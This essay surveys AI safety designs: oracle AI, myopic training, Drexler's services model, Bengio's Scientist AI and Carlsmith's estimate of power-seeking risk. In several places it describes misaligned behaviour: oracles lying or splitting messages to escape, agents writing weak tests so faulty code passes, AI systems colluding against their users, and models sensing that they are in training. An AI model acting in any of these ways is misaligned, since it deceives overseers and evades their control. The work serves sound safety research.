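Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but restricts what the oracle can say. The designers list answers they are confident cannot lead to the oracle's release. In the extreme case, the list is just "yes" and "no". If they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message, they can allow every shorter message.

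An oracle's reward can depend on what happens after people act on its answer. Suppose the oracle is asked which company on a list *L* will have the best-performing stock next week. Its reward is (|*L*| − *r*)/(|*L*| − 1), where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r* is the rank of the one it chose. The reward is 1 if it chose the best performer and 0 if it chose the worst.

Answers can still be self-fulfilling. If the oracle names a stock, for example, investors may bid up its price. The design therefore works best for questions whose best answer stays the same after people hear it. It can also handle questions that have no objective score. A funder looking for a promising research project could pay for both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out in the funder's own opinion.

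### Why rewards must not carry over

Both designs are *episodic*, meaning that the oracle gets its whole reward for a question before the episode ends, and its objective includes nothing after that. Neither design works without this condition.

Suppose the designers of a low-bandwidth oracle trust any 5-bit message, which allows 32 answers. If the oracle maximizes its total reward over two questions, it is in effect choosing one 10-bit message out of 1,024, and nobody has checked that all of those are safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that two separate oracles raise the same problem. If neither gets its reward until both have answered, each can supply half of a dangerous message. They propose checking, rewarding and shutting down the first oracle before starting the second.

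The counterfactual oracle fails in a different way. If it cares about later rewards, the formula gains a third term:

*p* × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | erased] + (1 − *p*) × *c* + E[later rewards | *o*]

The new term depends on what people do after reading *o*, which is exactly the influence that the design was supposed to remove.

In an invented example, a company's profit averages 6 with a variance of 4 if nobody reads the forecast, and the probability of erasure, *p*, is 1%. If the owners read a forecast of 0, they will sell the business and buy government bonds with a fixed return. An honest forecast of 6 has an expected score of −4 if erased, which contributes −0.04 to the expected reward. A forecast of 0 has an expected score of −40 and contributes −0.4, so lying lowers the expected reward by 0.36. But the owners will read the forecast 99% of the time, and the oracle can then predict the return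 on the bonds perfectly. Each later question then contributes 0 instead of −0.04, an average gain of 0.0396. If the oracle cares about ten later questions, the total gain is 0.396, so lying gives it a higher expected reward. Making erasures rarer won't prevent this, because a smaller *p* reduces the loss and the gain by almost the same proportion.

The oracle in this example needs no memory, only a concern, when it answers, for the scores it will get later. Training could put that motive into the weights of a stateless system, and a system with complete records of its past could lack it. A chatbot that starts each session blank therefore doesn't automatically meet Armstrong and O'Rourke's requirement that rewards be episodic.

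### Myopia

Researchers call a system *myopic* if it optimizes only for the current step, and an episodic oracle is a simple case. The idea also applies to systems that act. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent is not myopic, because it maximizes the sum of its rewards over all steps, with later rewards discounted. It can therefore get more reward by taking a harmless-looking step that sets up a bad one. For example, a coding agent that writes the tests before the program might write weak tests so that a faulty program will pass.

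*MONA* (2025) describes a training method that rewards each action only for its immediate result, so that the agent gains nothing from such preparation. To keep the agent useful on longer tasks, an overseer adds approval for steps that seem likely to help later. The overseer bases this approval on foresight and not on how things turn out, so the agent can't earn it with a scheme that works for reasons the overseer doesn't understand. The method is weaker when a single step is very long or has large effects, because such a step is hard for anyone to judge.

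*MONA* keeps the short horizon of the oracle designs but not their passivity, so a developer can remove one restriction and still get some safety from the other.

But myopic rewards don't guarantee a myopic system. Armstrong and O'Rourke model the oracle as something that maximizes the reward they specify, while a trained network may end up with other aims. During a contest Armstrong ran in 2019, one participant complained that the discussion focused too much on incentives and not enough on which systems training would actually produce. Hudson lists several ways a predictor could learn to exploit its influence even if nobody trained it to. For example, it might search for the answer with the highest expected score, or customers might favor predictors whose forecasts come true.

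### Removing the limits

The safety of both oracle designs depends on limiting the oracle to answering questions and on making its reward episodic. With an internet connection, the counterfactual oracle could try to tamper with the scoring system, and the low-bandwidth oracle would no longer have to choose from a list of safe answers. Memory matters less directly, because a record of past answers gives an episodic oracle no reason to misbehave. But if the reward turned out not to be episodic, the record would help the oracle spread a dangerous message over many sessions.

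Only some of these restrictions are product limits. A developer can add an internet connection without training a new model, but a motive that comes from the training reward is much harder to change after release.

The argument that oracles are dangerous is affected differently. Armstrong and O'Rourke start with a system that can only answer questions and conclude that it might still escape. A system that can also act has more ways to escape, so their conclusion becomes stronger. Agents therefore lack a protection that these researchers had already judged inadequate by itself.

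An agent is also easy to build from an oracle. "Superintelligent Agents", an entry in the 2019 contest, proposed asking a counterfactual oracle what a committee of humans would recommend doing next, and then doing it. The committee could recommend further questions as well as actions. This procedure resembles the loop Tallinn had described to Karnofsky, except that the machine predicts human advice at every step.

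### How much work the framing drew

Armstrong's contest offered $1,000 for good questions to put to either design. The announcement, *Contest*, allotted $350 to the best question for each design and $300 to interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Shortly before the contest closed at the end of August 2019, Armstrong warned that some entrants clearly hadn't understood how the oracles worked. The results came out the following June.

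Still, the entries led to useful criticism. One person suggested that if the oracle's answer went unread, people should write down a week later the most useful message they could send to their past selves, and that the oracle should predict this message. The same person then warned that if a hostile AI emerged in the world where the answer went unread, it could write the message itself, and the oracle would deliver it to the present. After discussing this with another participant, the person concluded that suspending the use of oracles for a while each time an answer was erased unread would keep such messages from passing back through a chain of oracles, though a message could still go back one step. The oracle in this example has no bad motives, so even a perfectly episodic reward would not remove the problem.

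Research on question-answering oracles spans many years but includes few papers. Hudson traces the concern about oracles' influence on outcomes to Armstrong and O'Rourke. Economists and computer scientists study the same effect under the name *performative prediction*, a term from 2020, but most of that literature is about stability and accuracy, not hostile machines. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) credits Armstrong and O'Rourke with the idea of keeping an AI safe by only letting it answer questions, and connects it to Scientist AI, a current plan for a predictor without goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) cites the 2012 oracle paper.

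Larger research programs also use question answering. In *debate*, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for competing answers and a human judges between them. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which the Alignment Research Center posed in 2021, is the problem of getting a system to report what it has worked out even if people can't check the report. Both address the difficulty of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors. That difficulty arises with agents too, so neither program should be counted as a result of the oracle framing. In the standard example for eliciting latent knowledge, the AI is an agent that operates the security system of a vault.

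Ideas from these programs also influenced the contest's work on oracles. One entrant proposed using the counterfactual oracle for *iterated amplification*, an existing scheme in which a person answers a hard question by consulting an AI on easier parts of it. Another asked why anyone would build such an oracle when ordinary supervised learning, which trains a system on examples of correct answers, might do the same.

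There is good evidence that oracle framings directed the technical work of a small group of theorists, but only weak evidence that they directed anyone else's. A citation shows that a later researcher knew of the oracle papers, but not that the researcher would otherwise have worked on something else. Karnofsky recorded when he adopted the tool idea, whom he discussed it with and why he dropped it. Oracle researchers seem to have left no comparable account, so it is hard to say whether the oracle framing kept anyone from working on agents.

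## Two designs that keep the limits on purpose: Drexler's AI services and Bengio's Scientist AI

Researchers studying oracles mostly began with a dangerous agent and asked how to restrain it. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, each looked for a way to get the benefits of advanced AI without building that agent. Drexler thought very capable AI could consist of many limited services. Bengio wants a system that predicts and explains but has no goals. Both recommend keeping certain limits for safety, even if developers know how to remove them.

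### General ability from many services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) objected that studies of superintelligence usually assumed a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealized model of human decision makers. Drexler's alternative, *Comprehensive AI Services* (CAIS), started from how people produce AI, which is through research and development that yields systems for particular tasks. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time. Superhuman translation would count, even though it takes detailed knowledge of engineering, history and science, but a system told to make as much money as possible for as long as it runs would not.

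Drexler thought the collection of services could eventually handle any task, because developing a new service is itself a service. If a hospital needs software to read a new kind of scan, one service gathers training examples, another trains a model and a third tests it. The hospital gets a scan reader that does nothing else. Services for AI research could also speed up the development of better ones, so he expected AI to help improve AI at a growing rate without any agent rewriting itself.

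CAIS does not require services to be stateless or passive. Drexler counted agents as one class of service, and the LessWrong definition includes reinforcement learning agents that work in separate episodes. Services can also learn from experience. For example, self-driving cars can pool the data they record, which the manufacturer can use to train better software for the whole fleet. Drexler argued that nobody needs a single system that combines broad ability, open-ended goals and a continuous existence.

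### Objections to the services model

Drexler acknowledged that somebody could join the services into an agent, and he listed among the risks of his own model that advanced services would make dangerous agents easier to build. But he expected such agents to appear in a world that already had superintelligent services, which people could use to defend themselves. He wrote that these advantages would mitigate the problem of controlling an AGI without solving it. His optimism therefore depends on the services arriving before the agents, and on people using the services for defense in time.

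Others objected that competition rewards integrated agents, as Gwern had argued on economic grounds. Drexler replied that AI creates value by delivering services, so a general agent offers its owner nothing compelling that a set of services could not. He also argued that human oversight need not slow AI research, because people can guide and monitor the work without approving every step. He saw little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to machines.

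One critic answered that an agent that earns money with almost no supervision is very valuable to its owner, even if it adds nothing to the economy as a whole. Demand for agents has so far supported the critics' view. People evidently want a system that does a whole job for them, and OpenClaw's owners want one that keeps running. Drexler's point about strategic decisions is harder to judge, because sorting an inbox or fixing a bug is not a strategic decision.

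A long task also seems to need something to keep track of it. Drexler's main example was engineering design, which he thought people could divide into subtasks that don't resemble the work of an agent. For a bridge, one service might propose layouts, another calculate the loads and a third estimate costs, while engineers choose among the results. The drawings record the project's progress, so no single service has to remember it. This works as long as people decide what happens next. If a service reads the drawings and makes that decision, the system as a whole has both a memory and something that acts on it. Drexler accepted that the conditions that would prevent agent-like behavior from emerging needed further study.

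AI development since 2019 has raised a different problem. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, agrees with much of it but criticizes it for neglecting *foundation models*, which developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. The report had given the essay's author the impression that each task in the economy would have its own model, trained from scratch. Today the same network can translate a contract, write code and plan a trip. Drexler had argued that broad knowledge is compatible with a narrow task, and a company can still give a general model a narrow job. But instructions and permissions then limit the model, and these are much easier to change than a lack of skill.

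### Whether separate systems would collude

Drexler wanted services to check one another's work, which would offer little protection if they secretly cooperated against their users. In a chapter of his 2019 report, he argued that collusion among superintelligent oracles is fragile and easy to avoid. He later adapted the chapter for *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which examines what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested AI. In 2022 he argued on LessWrong that separate systems without a shared history would have difficulty colluding.

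An invented example shows why. A developer asks ten systems to look for a hidden flaw in a design and gives a reward *R* to any that reports one. If all ten keep quiet, the flaw remains and each gets a benefit *V*. Suppose each system thinks each of the others has a 90% chance of keeping quiet, independently of the rest. The chance that all nine others keep quiet is 0.9⁹, or about 39%, so silence is the better choice only if *V* is more than about 2.6 times *R*. With 30 systems, the chance falls to about 5%, and *V* has to be more than about 21 times *R*.

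A shared history would help the systems collude. They could test one another on small matters, agree on signals and punish any that reported the collusion. Clearing their memories between tasks takes away these methods, so statelessness matters to this argument.

Critics on LessWrong replied that systems much smarter than people would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain. Drexler thought that dismissing a promising approach would require something like a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. One critic conceded that a formal proof was unlikely, because some possible set of 20 superintelligences would include a defector. Another reader found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups, but thought that two unconstrained systems, as in debate, would almost certainly collude once they were capable enough.

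The 39% figure assumes that the systems decide independently. If the ten are copies of one network, they may all reason the same way and make the same choice. The chance of unanimous silence could then be close to 90%, and a system would do better by keeping quiet once *V* was slightly larger than *R*. Clearing the copies' memory between sessions doesn't give them the separate histories that Drexler's argument requires, because they still share their weights and so everything they learned in training. A developer would have to use systems with different training, which costs more than running one model many times.

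### A map of what depended on agency

In August 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of the hypotheses that divided AI alignment researchers. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Shah was a doctoral student, announced it in *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019). Shah knew Drexler's model well. He had summarized the 210-page report in *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*.

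One box in the diagram asked whether the first AGI would be best modeled as a "unitary, unbounded, goal-directed agent". Cottier and Shah connected the answer to what researchers should work on:

| Research aim | What would favor it |
|---|---|
| Near-proof that a system is aligned before anyone runs it | The first AGI is a goal-directed agent, and its failures are very hard to notice in advance |
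| Correcting problems through feedback as they appear | People can avoid building that kind of agent |
| Safety work on current machine learning | Current methods lead to AGI without a fundamental change |
| Foundational theory | Current methods may not lead to AGI, or alignment needs much deeper insight into intelligence |

They called the question about agents a strong crux for the first of these aims. They associated the fear of unnoticed failures mostly with MIRI, and thought this fear depended significantly on whether AGI would be an agent. In their view, avoiding such agents would make it more likely that researchers could relax and correct course as they went.

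Cottier and Shah's map is better evidence about research priorities than anything in the oracle literature, because they wrote down which research aims depended on which assumptions. Drexler and Armstrong were among those who commented on drafts. The map records reasons for doing research, though, not how that research was funded. Cottier and Shah also warned that their arrows stood for loose support, not logical implication, and that they had chosen the hypotheses they found interesting. The choice between foundational theory and work on current systems depended mainly on a different question, whether machine learning would scale.

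The map also included the question of whether AI would continue to lack the traits people had expected of AGI: broad ability, long-term goals across many fields, and being "persistent and unitary". Foundation models now have the broad ability, and stored memory adds some of the persistence. It is less clear that any current product pursues long-term goals of its own. By the map's logic, the spread of agents strengthens the case for demanding proof-like assurance, but less than it would if those agents fully had all these traits.

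### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system modeled on an idealized scientist who tries to understand the world without wanting to change it. Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop the idea. Scientist AI has two main parts.

The **world model** proposes theories of cause and effect that would explain a set of data. It gives each theory *T* a weight that depends on how well the theory predicts the data *D* and how short it is:

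weight of *T* ∝ P(*D* | *T*) × 2^(−length of *T* in bits)

The **inference machine** takes a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, and returns the probability that *Y* is true. It does this by averaging over the theories according to their weights:

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × weight of *T*

Suppose two theories about a new chemical explain the evidence equally well. One implies an 80% chance that it is toxic, and the other implies 2%. The average is 41%, which is a clear warning. A system that settled on one theory might have picked the one that implies 2%. In practice nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average.

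The design also distinguishes "someone wrote *X*" from "*X* is true". A language model learns to continue human text, so it may imitate the goals and lies of the people who wrote it. Scientist AI treats the text as evidence that somebody made a claim, and looks for possible causes, such as the claim being true or the writer's motives.

Bengio and colleagues say that an agent needs intelligence, *affordances* (the actions open to it) and *goal-directedness* (a preference for some outcomes over others). A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. They argue that removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. For extra safety, they restrict both affordances and goal-directedness in Scientist AI. It can only output probabilities, and its training should give it no reason to prefer one future to another.

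The paper also gives a reason to expect that the theories themselves won't contain hidden agendas. A theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to write down, and every 10 extra bits cut its weight by a factor of 1,024. This makes hidden agendas less likely but doesn't rule them out, since a longer theory can still end up with more weight than a shorter one if it explains the data much better. The paper calls for more research on this.

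### What the design says about memory

According to Bengio and colleagues, an agent has to keep track of what it has chosen to value, so goal-directedness requires a persistent state. They therefore want each query to go to a "fresh instance". The answer may depend only on the current question, and two identical questions must get the same answer. If the network uses working memory to read a long question, that memory resets before the next question.

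The rule covers only memory between queries. The world model keeps what it has learned, and the results of new experiments go into its data. Starting each query without memory also doesn't rule out a lasting goal, since training could put one into the weights. To prevent that, Bengio and colleagues rely on a training objective that has no connection to real-world events. They also worry that a hidden agent could work out its situation from clues in the question. They suggest not mentioning the AI in the question, or asking about a hypothetical world in which its answer has no influence, as in the counterfactual oracle design.

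LawZero's formal safety case from the summer of 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, relies less on the absence of memory. It defines the predictor as stateless, with no writable memory that lasts between queries, but the surrounding software may include earlier queries in the context it sends, much as a chatbot product resends a conversation. The safety case describes statelessness as only "a further mitigation" against strategies that need a lasting state. Its central requirement is *consequence-invariant* training, which never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor may forecast the effects of its answers, but training doesn't favor answers that bring about a particular effect.

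### The 2026 safety case

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

If predictors are grouped by their approximate error on the training objective, *R* is the largest share in any group that would be dangerous before training. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

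The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether *R* and *C* are small, and nobody can calculate either directly. LawZero's researchers expect *C* to be small because training contains no signal that points toward harm. They expect *R* to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, the predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

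They say that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because a single bias, such as underrating slow psychological harm, could produce most of the 10,000 errors. Statelessness probably helps keep *R* small, though the safety case doesn't make this connection explicit. A predictor without memory must have the whole harmful pattern built into its weights, while one that could write notes might coordinate its errors as it went along.

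A separate guardrail estimates how much an answer would raise the risk of harm compared with giving no answer, and withholds it if the increase is too large. It is needed because even a predictor without goals can affect what it predicts. Sometimes every possible forecast would become inaccurate once people acted on it, and the software may then release the one that comes closest to being right. In Hudson's hospital example that would be 70%, the forecast that leaves patients without extra care. The guardrail might let this forecast through, since patients might get no extra care without a forecast either. The hospital could avoid the problem by asking how likely death would be *without* extra care (90%), but someone would have to think to ask that.

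### What LawZero has built

LawZero has published much more theory than working software. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the safety case, describes the result as a formal argument that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. On July 27, 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA. It called the resources essential for training and evaluating core components at scale, which suggests that most of the large-scale training was still to come.

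Besides the 2025 proposal and a non-technical overview, LawZero's research page lists experiments on other developers' language models. In the experiments, researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models from three families could identify it, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers use in training. The researchers suggest that a model might use such signals to recognize that it is in training. If so, it could learn something about its situation without any memory of earlier sessions, and fresh instances would offer less protection than Bengio and his coauthors hoped in the 2025 proposal.

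The first practical version will probably fall short of the full design. Bengio and colleagues planned to start with a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing language model and train a predictor from scratch later. The 2026 safety case assumes the predictor doesn't start from a language model, so its theorem would not cover the early guardrail.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

Tallinn had pointed out to Karnofsky that a simple loop can turn any non-agent into an agent, and Bengio and colleagues concede this about their own system. A user can add the latest observations to each new question and have other software carry out the answers. The questions then supply the memory and the software supplies the action, without any retraining.

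Bengio and colleagues respond that a second copy of Scientist AI could check each question and answer and block the dangerous ones. They add that technical measures won't be enough without security, regulation and international treaties. A thief who copied the system could leave out the guardrail.

Careful developers might still benefit from building an agent this way, because the goal would be in code that people can inspect and the predictor would have no reason to hide a plan's risks. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, with its guardrails, could be a good starting point if society insists on having agents. But they also warn that asking for plans could bring back some of the dangers of pursuing rewards, because a plan that is very likely to succeed may include steps such as gaining power. The 2026 safety case doesn't cover agents built on the predictor.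 LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions, so it expects to loosen the limit it chose.

### Removing the limits

| Premise removed | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|
| Services have bounded tasks | Drexler's case for safety weakens, but general ability still doesn't require a single agent |
| Services have no shared history | His argument against collusion clearly weakens |
| Scientist AI keeps no memory between queries | The 2025 case weakens; the 2026 case loses a secondary safeguard |
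| Scientist AI takes no actions | The claim about the predictor can stand, but it no longer shows that the whole system is safe |
| Training ignores the consequences of answers | The 2026 case fails |

The arguments depend on several of these premises, which counts against the view that only public reassurance ever depended on such limits. But Drexler and Bengio argued that AI would be safer if people kept certain limits, and they were not relying on the limits of any existing product. A developer who ignores their advice doesn't refute it. Agents with memory do count against Drexler's forecast that open-ended agents would offer little extra value.

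When designers limit a system for safety, they also record what the limit is for. An engineer who wanted to give Scientist AI a memory could look up which protections depend on its not having one. OpenAI, by contrast, added memory to ChatGPT to improve a product that forgot things. Some deliberate limits are also harder to remove. To reward Scientist AI for the effects of its answers, a developer would have to retrain it.

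However, a deliberate limit is still a commercial disadvantage. A company that sells a predictor has to compete with companies that sell agents, though LawZero can resist this pressure longer than most because it is a nonprofit. Its plan to use Scientist AI as a guardrail partly avoids the problem, since a company could keep selling agents and use the predictor to check their actions.

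## Carlsmith's six-step estimate and its reviewers

Joseph Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk from AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely it is that by 2070 AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. By an existential catastrophe he meant, loosely, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability. One premise covers the commercial pull toward agents, so we can remove the doubt about whether anyone will want them and calculate how much the estimate changes.

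### The systems he had in mind

Carlsmith limited the argument to what he called APS systems, which have three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, and carries them out.
- *Strategic awareness*: its model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

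AlphaGo plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness because it models only a Go board. A language model that writes a good business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it chose the words to further some objective of its own.

Carlsmith's definition of an APS system requires neither memory nor action in the world. He wrote that a system can qualify even if it only answers questions, learns nothing once in use, and has no objectives between tasks. He also counted a system as deployed if people carry out its instructions. A stateless oracle could therefore be an APS system, as long as it chose its answers for their effects. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle, which looks for an answer that will get it released, would qualify if it were capable enough.

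Carlsmith's report later discusses memory as something that could make a system harder to control. He thought a system's future capabilities would be easier to predict if its weights stayed fixed after training, but people may want systems that learn on the job and "remember" earlier events. ChatGPT's memory falls between these cases because it changes the model's input but not its weights.

In a later essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith came closer to requiring memory. He added that an AI has to stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, and has to care about results far enough in the future that it has time to gain power and use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to benefit from stolen computing power. Stored notes or a very long session could help an AI stick to its plan. Carlsmith thought existing agents already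 met many of the conditions on his longer list.

### The six premises

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| **Feasibility**: people can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| **Incentives**: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| **Alignment difficulty**: it is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
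| **High-impact failures**: some systems in use seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| **Disempowerment**: the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| **Catastrophe**: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true. Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for cases that don't fit the premises exactly.

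Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave overall probabilities from about 0.1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

### Why he expected people to build planners

Carlsmith gave three reasons and put the most weight on usefulness. Running a company or a program of experiments requires choosing actions for their results, so a system that can't do this can do only part of the job. Like Bostrom and Gwern, he thought that even a system that leaves the final decision to people might work better if it planned internally.

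His next reason was that, with the available techniques, the cheapest way to automate many tasks may be to train one general planner and adapt it, even if narrower systems could do each task. Carlsmith counted this as an incentive too. If flammable wood makes the cheapest tables, he reasoned, manufacturers have an incentive to use it, even if customers would pay just as much for fire-resistant tables.

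Planning might also appear as a by-product of training. If developers train a large network hard enough to predict text, it may start to make plans internally, and the developers may be unable to tell. In a March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith called this reason more speculative than the others.

The remaining 20% came mostly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness aren't very useful. Carlsmith thought people had a poor record of predicting that an AI would need the same abilities humans use for a task. For example, he found it unclear whether models like GPT-3 did any high-level planning when they wrote complex code, though people had naturally expected the task to require it. He also took seriously Drexler's idea that collections of specialized systems might perform most tasks. But he pointed out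 that such a collection can itself plan and pursue goals that none of its parts pursues alone. In a company, for instance, one program might draft strategies, another predict their earnings, another judge whether they are legal and another divide the chosen strategy into tasks.

### What the doubt was worth

If we treat the incentives premise as certain, we divide Carlsmith's total by that premise's probability, which gives 5.1% ÷ 0.8, or about 6.4%. If we treat feasibility as certain too, the total becomes 6.4% ÷ 0.65, or about 9.9%. Doubt about incentives therefore lowered the estimate by a fifth, and doubt about both premises lowered it by almost half.

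This is only a rough guide to how much passivity mattered, because "people will have strong incentives to build planners" is a different claim from "AI products will act". A chatbot that leaves all action to its user could satisfy the incentives premise if it planned its answers, while a coding agent that worked by habit and had no strategic awareness might not. The arrival of agents is good evidence that companies want systems that pursue goals, but the feasibility premise also requires those systems to outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.

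If anything, dividing by 0.8 overstates the effect of the incentives premise, because it treats the danger as zero when strong incentives are absent. Carlsmith didn't believe that, and noted that somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity. In an appendix, he also tried a shorter version of the argument without the incentives premise, and lowered his probability for the alignment-difficulty premise only from 40% to 35%. These figures are consistent only if he gave that premise about a 15% chance of being true without strong incentives, since 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%.

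However, the probabilities of the other premises may change. Carlsmith put alignment difficulty at 40% partly because researchers would have up to 50 years to make progress. If APS systems arrive much sooner, that number should probably be higher. But early agents may fail in small, visible ways that lead companies and governments to act, which would make high-impact failures less likely.

Carlsmith also relied on some of the limits when he estimated the later premises. He listed short time horizons, restricted access to the outside world and control over how much a system's abilities can grow as ways to keep a misaligned system from seeking power. Lifting those limits could raise his figure for alignment difficulty. An increase from 40% to 50% would raise the total from 5.1% to 6.4%, the same increase as setting the incentives premise to 100%. That 25% increase is therefore roughly the most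 that the incentives premise alone could add, but the total could rise further if giving a system memory and the ability to act also makes alignment harder.

### The same calculation for the reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assess the draft. In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2021) published the reviews whose writers agreed to publication, with a summary of their probabilities. He labels the feasibility premise "Timelines" in the summary. Each total in the table below is the product of that reviewer's figures.

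| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Total | Incentives certain | Both certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.00002% | 0.0001% | 0.00015% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 0.41% | 0.51% | 1.7% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 0.52% | 0.65% | 2.6% |
| David Wallace (gave no figure for catastrophe) | 10% | 80% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 21% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
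| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 3.5% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.9% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 9.0% | 18% | 28% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 11% | 18% | 23% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 30% | 33% | 51% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 44% | 48% | 63% |

Thorstad, a philosopher, doubted the incentives step far more than the other reviewers did. Removing that doubt raises his overall estimate fivefold, but only from about one in 4.5 million to one in 900,000. He gave alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%, so his low estimate hardly depended on whether anyone would build planners.

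The total doubles for Nanda and the anonymous engineer, who each gave incentives 50%. Nanda's rises by nine percentage points. For Lifland and Kokotajlo, the most worried people in the table, the total rises by only about a ninth, because they had already given incentives about 90%.

Wallace's estimate changes the most when both premises are treated as certain, because he gave feasibility only 10%. His review also shows the risk of holding the other premises fixed. He suspected that people would need to understand an AI's goals fairly well before they could build an APS system. If somebody built one without that understanding, he would also have reason to raise his 30% for alignment difficulty.

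Apart from Thorstad, the reviewers in the table disagreed less about incentives than about any other premise. Their estimates for incentives ranged from 50% to 90%, compared with 15% to 80% for alignment difficulty and 10% to 95% for high-impact failures. Carlsmith published most of the reviews in December 2021, when the leading language models were still passive. He added Levinstein's in July 2023, after plugins and Auto-GPT came out, though Levinstein may have written it earlier. Levinstein's estimate for incentives was 65%, lower than Carlsmith's.

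In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares of MIRI called the 5% estimate "much too low". He put feasibility at 85%, a premise similar to Carlsmith's on alignment difficulty at 95%, and catastrophe after that at 95%, which together give about 77%. Because he didn't use a separate premise about incentives, removing doubt about them would not change this estimate.

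Soares and Kokotajlo also worried about the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the combined estimate. They may also forget how much the truth of an early step should raise their confidence in a later one. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the steps multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. Replying to comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith agreed that this was a real concern, but said that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many things have to be true at once.

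### Thorstad's later argument

Thorstad (2026) returned to Carlsmith's six premises in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He listed ways to challenge feasibility, disempowerment and catastrophe, and argued at length against the case for alignment difficulty and for power-seeking. He raised no objection to the remaining premise, incentives. He may still doubt it, but his case doesn't depend on AI remaining passive.

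Thorstad mainly argues that an agent can find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. He writes that he would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Reaching Carlsmith's conclusion requires showing that many AI systems would want power enough to accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad accepts that training often produces slightly wrong goals, as when researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys and it learned to collect keys. But he thinks the examples are far from enough to support the argument, and many of them involve very simple systems.

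He also told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do. Carlsmith had anticipated this point in 2021, when he wrote that an AI trained with bananas as rewards may learn exactly what people mean by good behavior and still care only about bananas.

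### The move above 10 percent

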